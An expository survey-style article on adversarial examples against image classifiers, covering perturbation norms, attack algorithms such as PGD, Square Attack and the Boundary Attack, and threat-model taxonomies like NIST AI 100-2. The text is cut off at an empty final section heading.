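# Families of adversarial attacks, and whether detecting and classifying adversarial examples depends on the family

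## Adversarial examples, attack algorithms and the three tasks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research on adversarial examples uses photographs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an image network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. People often cannot see such changes. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness.

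Researchers sort the many procedures for computing such changes into families, for instance by how each procedure measures the size of the change or by how much of the model the attacker can see. Whether the family matters depends a good deal on what one wants to do with the altered input.

### The definition and the usual formula

A classifier gives each possible class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Take an image x whose true label is y. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, call a second image x′ an adversarial example for x if the classifier's top class for x′ is not y, if x′ is still a valid image (every pixel value between 0 and 1), and if

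‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, often written δ. The bars with the subscript p denote a norm, which measures the perturbation's size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length. ε is the perturbation budget.

That definition tells an attacker when to stop but not where to look. The usual way to search is to replace the yes-or-no question "is the label wrong?" with the model's loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

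maximise L(x + δ, y) over all allowed perturbations δ,

where "allowed" usually means ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Nothing forces the allowed set to be a norm ball, though. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use the same formula with a general constraint set, which lets them treat recolouring and small spatial distortions as attacks too.

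An older version of the problem instead requires a wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. An attacker who maximises the loss tends to use the whole perturbation budget and push the image deep into the wrong class, while an attacker who minimises the perturbation stops just past the boundary between classes. Maximising the loss can also fail, because sometimes even the best perturbation within the budget leaves the label correct. The altered image is then, strictly speaking, not an adversarial example.

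The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their demonstration on deep networks drew wide attention from 2014 on, but the field is older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter. Before deep networks became the field's main focus, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already set up nearly the same optimisation problem as Szegedy and colleagues, with a cap on the distance from the original, and used it against detectors of malicious PDF files. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first appeared in 2013. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) still lists the 2014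 start date as a widespread misconception.

### Four pixels

A linear classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the model multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | |
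| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Every pixel moved by 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Pixels moved in proportion to their weights | 0.41 | 0.445 | 0.555 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| One pixel moved by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The original image belongs to class A. To lower the score, the attacker decreases pixels with positive weights and increases those with negative weights. Changing every pixel by 0.10 this way lowers the score by 0.10 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.60, which flips the label. Random noise of the same size would rarely flip the label, because only one of the sixteen ways to move four pixels up or down makes the score negative.

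The last two rows show that other patterns also cause the flip. An attacker who wants the shortest straight-line change changes the heavily weighted pixels more than the others. One who wants to change as few pixels as possible changes a single pixel by a large amount. The three perturbations have different shapes for the same model and image because each attacker measures size differently.

The more pixels an image has, the less each one needs to change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε can move the score by εmn. For an image of 784 pixels (the size of a standard scanned digit) with the same average weight as above, a change of about 0.0005 per pixel would move the score by 0.60. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that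 told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixels by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That change is not tiny, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

### The attack algorithms

An attack algorithm is a specific procedure for computing a perturbation. Seven of them turn up again and again in the research on families.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, carries the four-pixel trick over to neural networks. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the loss rise, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction at once:

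x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

One step takes little compute, and on a linear model it is the best possible L-infinity attack. On a deep network it only roughly approximates the best attack, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It usually starts from a random point in the allowed set. After each step it recomputes the gradient and, if the image has left the allowed set, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is their main reason for treating it as about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone.

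*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. It approximates the network by a linear classifier around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on average.

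The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for small perturbations, by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that penalises the correct answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built separate versions for L0 (the number of pixels changed), L2 and L-infinity. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a restricted set of pixels until it no longer finds a solution. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) accordingly calls Carlini-Wagner "a family of attacks", so the word "family" has more than one use in this literature.

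Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al.) needs no gradients, only the scores the model returns. At each step it picks a random square patch of the image, shifts its colours, and keeps the shift if the true class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The attack has L2 and L-infinity versions.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs even less information, only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The perturbation starts large and ends up roughly as small as those that gradient attacks find.

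All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds one by going through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the method adds the smallest extra perturbation that does, then trims the total back to a size limit. With a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, such patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen photographs, depending on the network.

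### An algorithm is not a threat model

PGD is an algorithm, so the name alone specifies rather little about an adversarial example. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including the norm and the budget, and the algorithm searches within those limits. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to evaluate detectors, ran PGD with seven L1, seven L2 and six L-infinity budgets, and with four different functions to maximise, which makes eighty variants. Conversely, one norm can cover several algorithms, and the study's L-infinity group contained five: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack and a version of PGD without the random start.

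A single altered image comes with no record of the budget or algorithm that produced it. In the four-pixel table, the image with proportional changes has a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.14 and a largest single change of 0.09, so it fits both an L2 budget of 0.15 and an L-infinity budget of 0.10. On the same linear model, FGSM and a full run of L-infinity PGD would produce the same image because the gradient never changes direction, so no one could tell from the image which algorithm was used. Deep networks are not linear, so the two algorithms generally produce different images on them, but experiments are needed to determine how visible the difference is.

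### Three tasks under one name

"Classifying adversarial examples" can mean three different tasks. If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign with PGD, a robust classifier should still output "stop sign", a detector should output "altered", and an attack identification system should output "PGD".

Of the three tasks, giving the altered input its true label has the most settled test. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some with access to the model's internals and some without. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Detection had no equivalent when Granese and colleagues wrote, so they built one. Attack identification is the least common of the three tasks. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) trains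 networks to do it, but separates it from detection and does not offer it as a defence. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) also lists detecting attacks and inferring their identity as separate applications of its method.

The three tasks require different things from the data. Attack identification works only if attacks leave different traces. A detector that has to catch attacks absent from its training data needs a trace that all attacks share and clean images lack. A model that has to give the right label doesn't need a trace; it has to ignore the perturbation, and may do so without producing any sign that one was there. If families differ sharply, attacks should therefore be easier to identify, but those absent from the training data may be harder to detect. Such differences wouldn't settle whether a model trained to resist one family also resists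 another.

### Measuring success

For the true-label task the standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after a stated attack. *ARBiBench* (2023) writes it as

robust accuracy = (number of i with C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / N,

where C is the classifier, A is an attack with a given norm and budget, and N is the number of test inputs. The A is easy to overlook. Mądry and colleagues report 46% for their network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, under their strongest attack, and 64% for weaker attacks prepared without access to the network. A robust accuracy quoted without its attack therefore says very little. It also helps to know the accuracy on unaltered inputs, since models trained for robustness still trail ordinary ones there, as *VanillaBench* reports. *ARBiBench* divides one figure by the other, so that a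 model with 90% ordinary accuracy and 45% robust accuracy scores 0.5.

In attack identification, overall accuracy can hide large differences between classes, which a confusion matrix shows. The matrix has one row for each true source and one column for each answer, and each cell counts how often that source received that answer. Souri and colleagues gave a network only the finished CIFAR-10 images and had it choose among five attacks and "clean". It named the correct source 57.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 73.5% on PGD images but only 12.0% on clean images, which is worse than random guessing among the six answers.

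A detector normally gives each input a suspicion score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the input counts as altered. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of clean inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial examples. Granese and colleagues test the detector only on altered images that changed the classifier's label. Robust accuracy also includes failed attacks, which count as successes for the model, so detection and robust classification are scored on different sets of images.

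The two detection measures can give different impressions of the same detector. Granese and colleagues tested the detector from *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which compares a model's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. Against PGD with L1 budgets and the usual loss, it reached an average AUROC of 92.8% on CIFAR-10, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 25.1%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were adversarial, such a detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 25,000 false alarms.

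## Grouping attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access

Attacks that have the same entry on any line of a threat model, such as the attacker's goal, form a family, so writing out an attack's threat model also classifies it.

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to block photographs of knives, and a seller wants to get one listed. The seller's threat model might look like this:

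| Question | Answer | Family |
|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | After training, by altering a photograph | Evasion |
| What counts as success? | The label "spoon" | Targeted |
| What does the attacker know about the model? | Nothing beyond its public description | Black-box |
| What does the marketplace send back? | The five likeliest labels, with scores | Score-based |
| How often can the attacker try? | 1,000 times | Query-based |
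| How large may the change be? | 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | L-infinity |

The attack belongs to all six families. If the marketplace stops returning scores, the attack becomes decision-based. If the marketplace also bans sellers after one rejected photograph, the seller has to prepare the photograph on another model and hope that it also works on the marketplace's model.

### Goals

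A poisoning attack interferes with training by adding or changing training examples, or by tampering with the model's parameters, so that the finished model misbehaves. An evasion attack alters an input to produce an adversarial example, without changing the model. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to inputs they want the model to get wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. An input with a backdoor pattern fits the definition of an adversarial example, but it works only because someone tampered with the model first.

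An evasion attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular label. With f for the classifier, y for the true label and t for the label the attacker wants, the two conditions are

untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ y
targeted: f(x + δ) = t.

On a classifier with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attacker has one.

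### From intrusion detectors to the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The taxonomy's basic scheme is about twenty years old. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used three axes to sort attacks on an example system that learns to tell normal network traffic from intrusions.

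- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training process. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, such as any intrusion at all that gets through.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless.

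Each axis has two options, which makes eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous range. In their terms, altering malicious traffic to evade a trained detector is an exploratory integrity attack.

The 2006 definition of "targeted" differs from the one now used for adversarial examples. An attacker who alters one chosen photograph of a stop sign and accepts any wrong label is running a targeted attack in the 2006 sense but an untargeted one in the current sense. Both senses appear in the NIST taxonomy, in which a targeted evasion attack aims at a chosen label, while targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen inputs.

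Later taxonomies kept the same general structure. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2006 paper, published one that grew out of a 2010 talk. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) sorted attacks by stage of a system's life, from training to use. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), a NIST draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, never became final. A 2023 draft by Oprea and Vassilev replaced it and began the AI 100-2 series.

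In the latest final edition of AI 100-2, from March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones. Within each group they sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but no longer by specificity. The goals for predictive systems are Barreno's two plus the theft of private information about the data or the model. The six capabilities include control of training data, control of test data and the ability to send queries. An ordinary adversarial example violates integrity, is used after training and requires control of test data.

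NIST published a draft successor to the 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft keeps the hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, but NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which act on their own rather than just answer. The 2025 edition remains the reference for image classifiers.

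### Knowledge and feedback

White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the white-box case mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. The NIST definition also includes adaptive attackers, who know about the defences as well. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall between the two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters.

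Black-box attacks differ in which model outputs they use. Score-based attacks, such as Square Attack, use the model's confidence in each class, while decision-based attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Some black-box attacks use gradients. An attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the model's internals by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. The HopSkipJump attack estimates it from labels alone. "Gradient-based" can therefore describe either the attacker's access to the model or how the attack computes its next step, and an attack can be gradient-based in one sense but not the other.

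An attacker who gets no feedback from the target model can still use transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the result to the target. This often works, and several studies that Vassilev and colleagues cite attribute this to overlap in the decision boundaries that different models learn.

### Half of the black-box threat models are empty

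"Black-box" still covers attackers with very different resources. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, collected 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four assumptions. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey common in security research.)

- **Interactive queries.** The attacker either can or cannot try inputs on the target before the real attempt.
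- **Feedback.** Each query returns the label only, scores for the k likeliest labels, or scores for every label.
- **Quality of the attacker's data.** The data may have no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data on which the target was trained.
- **Quantity of the attacker's data.** There either is or isn't enough to train a useful model.

An attacker who cannot query the model gets no feedback, so there are four kinds of access. Combining these with three levels of quality and two of quantity gives 24 threat models. Suya and colleagues found no attacks in 12 of them.

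No attack in the survey assumed that the attacker has plenty of data but that it matches the target's training data only partly or not at all. This may be the most realistic case. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier probably can't get the hospital's scans but can download a million ordinary photographs.

The other large gap is in attacks that use top-k scores, which many commercial services return. Only one existing attack, a version of NES, was designed for them. Suya and colleagues built a second by adapting Square Attack, and compared the two on targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and only the top label's score visible. The adapted Square Attack did much better than NES, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both.

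That result can occur if few people have worked on attacks that use scores. The extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, since an attacker who sees a score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, but the best published attack that uses it may still be worse. A defender can therefore learn more from an access-based family about what information attackers have than about how well its current attacks perform.

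Comparisons between papers have the same problem. Suya and colleagues found that some new attacks had beaten older ones only because the new ones had more resources. When the researchers gave one older attack the substitute models that the newer attack had used, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared. Papers usually give each transfer attack the same number of steps, which puts fast attacks at a disadvantage. Some of these succeed more often when every attack gets the same computing time instead.

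Some attacks fit the four axes badly. Hybrid attacks prepare an image on a substitute model and then refine it with queries to the target, so they would fall into both groups if attacks were simply divided into transfer and query-based. The data quality axis doesn't apply to attacks that use no data, and Suya and colleagues file these under "no overlap", mainly for convenience.

### Who knows more

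Attackers' knowledge doesn't fit on a single scale from white-box to grey-box to black-box, because two grey-box attackers can know quite different things. One might know the architecture but have no data, while another has the training data but doesn't know the architecture. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) propose an ordering that accounts for such differences.

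Roughly, one piece of information ranks above another if an attacker who has the first can work out the second with a reasonable amount of computing. The model's parameters rank above its scores, because anyone with the parameters can run the model. Scores rank above labels, because the label is just the class with the highest score. An exact architecture ranks above a list of candidates that includes it. This ranking is a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be compared. Scores and architecture are one such pair, because an attacker can't work out either from the other.

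Fenaux and Kerschbaum build such orderings for four categories of knowledge: the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. None of the attack papers they gathered assumed that the attacker knew anything about a defence. This limits how useful these families are for judging detectors, because an attacker who knows about the detector can design attacks to evade it.

They then compared published success rates by what each attacker knew. The figures below are for untargeted attacks on undefended networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

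| What the attacker has | Attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | LGV, white-box version | 97.1% |
| Scores from queries | Pixle | 98.5% |
| Labels from queries | MASSA | 99.5% |
| Training data and procedure, no queries | BIA, transfer version | 93.5% |
| Training data and procedure, no queries | ATA, transfer version | 79.7% |
| Training data and procedure, no queries | LGV, transfer version | 72.4% |

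Fenaux and Kerschbaum largely agree with the usual view that access to the model matters most. But they conclude that a transfer attacker can make up for missing access with knowledge of the data and the training procedure, and that transfer attacks may be easier than people thought.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The networks and perturbation budgets differ from row to row. BIA could change every pixel by up to 10/256, ATA could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and LGV's budget is not stated. A fourth transfer attack, SSAH, succeeded only 19.1% of the time on the one network listed, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum left it out of the comparison. A very similar network misclassifies a larger share of unaltered photographs than that, so the underlying papers probably don't all count success in the same way.

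Counting is a problem in general. The networks that BIA attacked already mislabelled about 25% of unaltered photographs, and an untargeted attack gets those for free. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest correcting for it with

score = (success rate)² − (error rate on unaltered images)².

For BIA this gives 0.935² − 0.251² ≈ 0.81, which is still high. LGV's transfer version scored only 0.15 against a network called Inception-v3, where it succeeded 45.4% of the time and the network's error rate without any attack was already about 24%.

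The most important qualification is that all three transfer attacks in the table had the target's own training data. Suya and colleagues classify this as complete overlap, the level most generous to the attacker, and cite work in which removing the overlap weakened attacks considerably. None of the transfer attacks had been tested on defended models either. The result does show that cutting off queries is poor protection for an ordinary network trained on public data, but it provides little evidence about attackers who have to guess what the training data looked like.

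### One attack, several families

The seller's attack on the marketplace belonged to six families, and Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) formally explain why in *PRAT*. PRAT, short for "profiling adversarial attacks", is their name for the task of working out from an adversarial example which attack made it.

They describe an attack algorithm by two sets of settings. One holds numbers, such as the perturbation budget. The other holds design choices, and a choice qualifies only if a single answer to it covers a range of existing attacks. Their three examples are whether the attack uses the model's gradients, whether a black-box attack uses scores, and whether the perturbation has to work on many images or just one. Each choice i splits attacks into two families, Fᵢᵃ and Fᵢᵇ, under two rules:

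Fᵢᵃ ∩ Fᵢᵇ = ∅ for every choice i
Fᵢᵃ ∩ Fⱼᵃ may contain attacks when i and j are different choices.

Under the first rule, an attack can't have both answers to the same question. Under the second, answers to different questions can be combined, so an attack belongs to one family for each question that applies to it. This scheme counts the norm as one of the numbers, although it also seems to qualify as a design choice, and many researchers group attacks by norm.

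Six attacks show how the overlap works. The sixth is the transfer version of LGV.

| Attack | Uses the target's gradients | Feedback it needs | Scope | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | None beyond the model itself | One image | Either |
| DeepFool | Yes | None beyond the model itself | One image | Untargeted |
| Universal perturbation | Yes | None beyond the model itself | Many images | Untargeted |
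| Square Attack | No | Scores | One image | Either |
| Boundary Attack | No | Labels | One image | Either |
| LGV by transfer | No | None | One image | Untargeted, as tested |

Each column sorts the attacks into groups that don't overlap, but the groups differ from column to column. PGD and the universal perturbation both use gradients but differ in scope. PGD and the Boundary Attack have the same scope, but only PGD uses gradients.

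Scope has its own column because it changes what an attacker has to do during the attack. An input-specific attack may need hundreds of queries for every image, while a universal attack uses a pattern prepared in advance. Vassilev and colleagues note that universal perturbations also carry over between network architectures. An attacker can therefore compute one on their own model and use it against a model they have never queried. Used this way, the attack belongs to the same gradient and feedback families as LGV by transfer.

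The table also shows a weakness in the formal scheme. Ambati and colleagues treat feedback as a yes-or-no choice in which "no scores" means decision-based, but LGV by transfer uses neither scores nor decisions, and PGD needs neither. Suya and colleagues avoid this problem by asking first whether the attacker can send queries and only then what the queries return.

### How sorting goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat an algorithm's name as a threat model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum find five different attackers in the original PGD paper by Mądry and colleagues. Two know the target's parameters. The other three run PGD on another network and transfer the result to the target, and one of those three doesn't know the target's architecture. LGV likewise appears twice in the ImageNet figures, once for each kind of attacker.

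Lists of attack families often sort attacks by more than one criterion, so one attack can fit several families. For their experiments, Ambati and colleagues sort 13 attacks into gradient-based, decision-based and universal, categories that reflect three separate design choices. Both of their universal attacks are white-box, and the better known of the two uses the target's gradients to compute its pattern. An identification system that called it gradient-based would be correct about the attack but would be marked wrong. The NIST index similarly lists "evasion" and "black-box evasion" as separate entries under integrity violations. This overlap is harmless in an index, but it matters in a test where each example must have exactly one correct family.

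Even on a single axis, it can be unclear which family an attack belongs to. Ambati and colleagues include very simple attacks such as adding Gaussian noise, blurring the image, and adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They classify these three as decision-based in their text, but as both gradient-based and black-box in their summary table. This means there are six gradient-based and five decision-based attacks according to the text, but nine and two according to the table.

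The mistake is probably in the table, because none of the three attacks needs a gradient. But "decision-based" may not be right either. An attack that increases the noise until the label changes uses the model's decisions, while one that adds a fixed amount of noise uses no feedback, and both can produce the same image.

In the text's grouping, four of the five decision-based attacks are noise, blur or a loss of contrast, and only the Boundary Attack searches for a small perturbation. A system could therefore score well on this family by learning to recognise blurry or speckled pictures, without learning anything about how attackers use a model's decisions.

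Real attackers also use such simple methods. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation. Nobody can tell from a blurred image alone whether the attacker first tried other versions on the detector, so its place on the feedback axis is unknown.

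## Grouping attacks by the change allowed to the input

Anyone with both the original image and the altered one can measure the difference between them without knowing how the attacker found it. Most image researchers therefore group attacks by the change they are allowed to make. The most common families limit the size of the change, as measured by a norm such as L2. Others limit how far the attacker may rotate, warp or recolour the image, or which part of it they may alter. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes every such set of allowed changes by a type and a strength, such as "L2" and "0.5".

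### Four measures of one perturbation

For a perturbation that changes an image's n values by δ₁, …, δₙ, the four usual measures are

The size of a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) to the input can be measured in four ways. L0, written ‖δ‖₀, is the number of nonzero δᵢ. L1 is ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, and L2 is ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). L-infinity, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest |δᵢ|.

The L1 and L2 norms are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of the formula (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 value unchanged instead of doubling it.

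Take the four-pixel model with weights 2, −1, 1 and −2, and suppose the attacker changes the pixels by −0.10, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.10. The score falls by 0.50, from +0.40 to −0.10, and the label flips. This perturbation has an L0 size of 4, an L1 size of 0.30, an L2 length of √0.025 ≈ 0.158 and an L-infinity size of 0.10. Two other perturbations lower the score by exactly as much:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
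|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.083 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.167 | **0.083** |
| In proportion to the weights | 4 | 0.30 | **0.158** | 0.10 |
| One pixel by 0.25 | **1** | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The smallest figure in each column is in bold. An L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker does best to make small changes to every value. An L1 limit applies to the total size of the changes, so the attacker does best to change only the few values that matter most. An L0 limit restricts how many values change but not by how much. L2 lies between L1 and L-infinity, since one change of 0.25 counts the same as 25 changes of 0.05 under L2 but only five under L1.

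*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the pattern with dual norms. On a linear model, the most an attacker can change the score is the budget times the dual norm of the weights. For an L-infinity budget, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values (6 here). For L2 it is their Euclidean length (3.16), and for L1 it is the largest absolute value (2). Dividing 0.50 by these numbers gives the bold figures for the last three norms.

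Colour images have three values per pixel, which makes L0 ambiguous. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values changes, while others count the values separately.

### The usual budgets on a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, use the common budgets of 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 reaches

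L2 length: √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74
L1 size: 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4.

That is about 3.5 times the L2 budget and 8 times the L1 budget, so the L-infinity set doesn't fit inside either of the others. It doesn't contain them either, because changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L1 and L2 budgets but is 16 times the L-infinity budget.

For any two norms with p < q and an image of d values, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the condition under which neither set contains the other:

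ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q.

For L1 and L2 the condition is 0.5 < 12 < 27.7, which holds, and the other two pairs also satisfy it. If the L2 budget were 1.8 instead of 0.5, the L2 set would contain the L-infinity set, so every L-infinity attack would also be an L2 attack. How two families relate therefore depends on their budgets as well as their norms.

With the usual budgets, a perturbation can belong to any one of the three sets, any two, or all three:

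| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 values by 0.5 | 12 | 2.45 | 0.5 | L1 |
| One value by 0.1, the rest by 0.005 | 15.5 | 0.29 | 0.1 | L2 |
| All values by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L-infinity |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L1, L2 |
| 380 values by 8/255 | 11.9 | 0.61 | 0.031 | L1, L-infinity |
| All values by 2/255 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 | L2, L-infinity |
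| 256 values by 0.03 | 7.7 | 0.48 | 0.03 | All three |

Any perturbation with an L2 length below about 0.22 belongs to the L2 set and at least one of the L1 and L-infinity sets. Croce and Hein's formula gives this length for the shortest perturbation outside both the L1 and L-infinity sets. That perturbation changes one value by slightly more than 8/255 and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the other 3,071 values.

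### Attacks explore only part of their set

Although the sets overlap, the attacks may produce examples that lie outside the overlap. Croce and Hein ran L1 and L-infinity attacks on ordinarily trained networks for four image datasets, with smaller budgets than usual (on CIFAR-10, 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L-infinity). No adversarial example from either attack fell inside the other attack's set. One would expect this from attacks that use their whole budget. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity attack that moves every value by 2/255 makes a change with an L1 size of 24, twelve times the L1 budget.

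The overlap also contains plenty of adversarial examples, so the reason lies in how the attacks search. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested three L1 attacks on ordinary networks, keeping the L1 budget but capping the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their usual success with caps of at most 32/255. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many values.

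In one of these tests on CIFAR-10, an attack with an L1 budget of 4 and an L∞ cap of 8/255 succeeded on 93.0% of images, compared with 96.9% without the cap. Any perturbation within those two limits has an L2 length of at most √(4 × 8/255) ≈ 0.35, so all of these successful examples satisfy the usual L1, L2 and L∞ budgets. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed finished perturbations to the cap instead of applying it during the search, success was up to 88 percentage points lower. How much the cap reduced the attack's success varied more among adversarially trained networks.

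For an ordinary network, "L1 attack" can describe how the attacker searched but nothing distinctive about the image. A system that infers the norm from the image has to rely on patterns that particular algorithms tend to produce, and an attacker can easily change those patterns.

The division into L1 and L2 is somewhat arbitrary. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) ran attacks for values of p between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.05. To make the attacks comparable, they set each perturbation budget so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its usual level. Perturbations with p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few values and changing the image smoothly, although the best p depended on the model and dataset. The results do not suggest a natural break between an L1 family and an L2 family.

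### Families that no norm describes well

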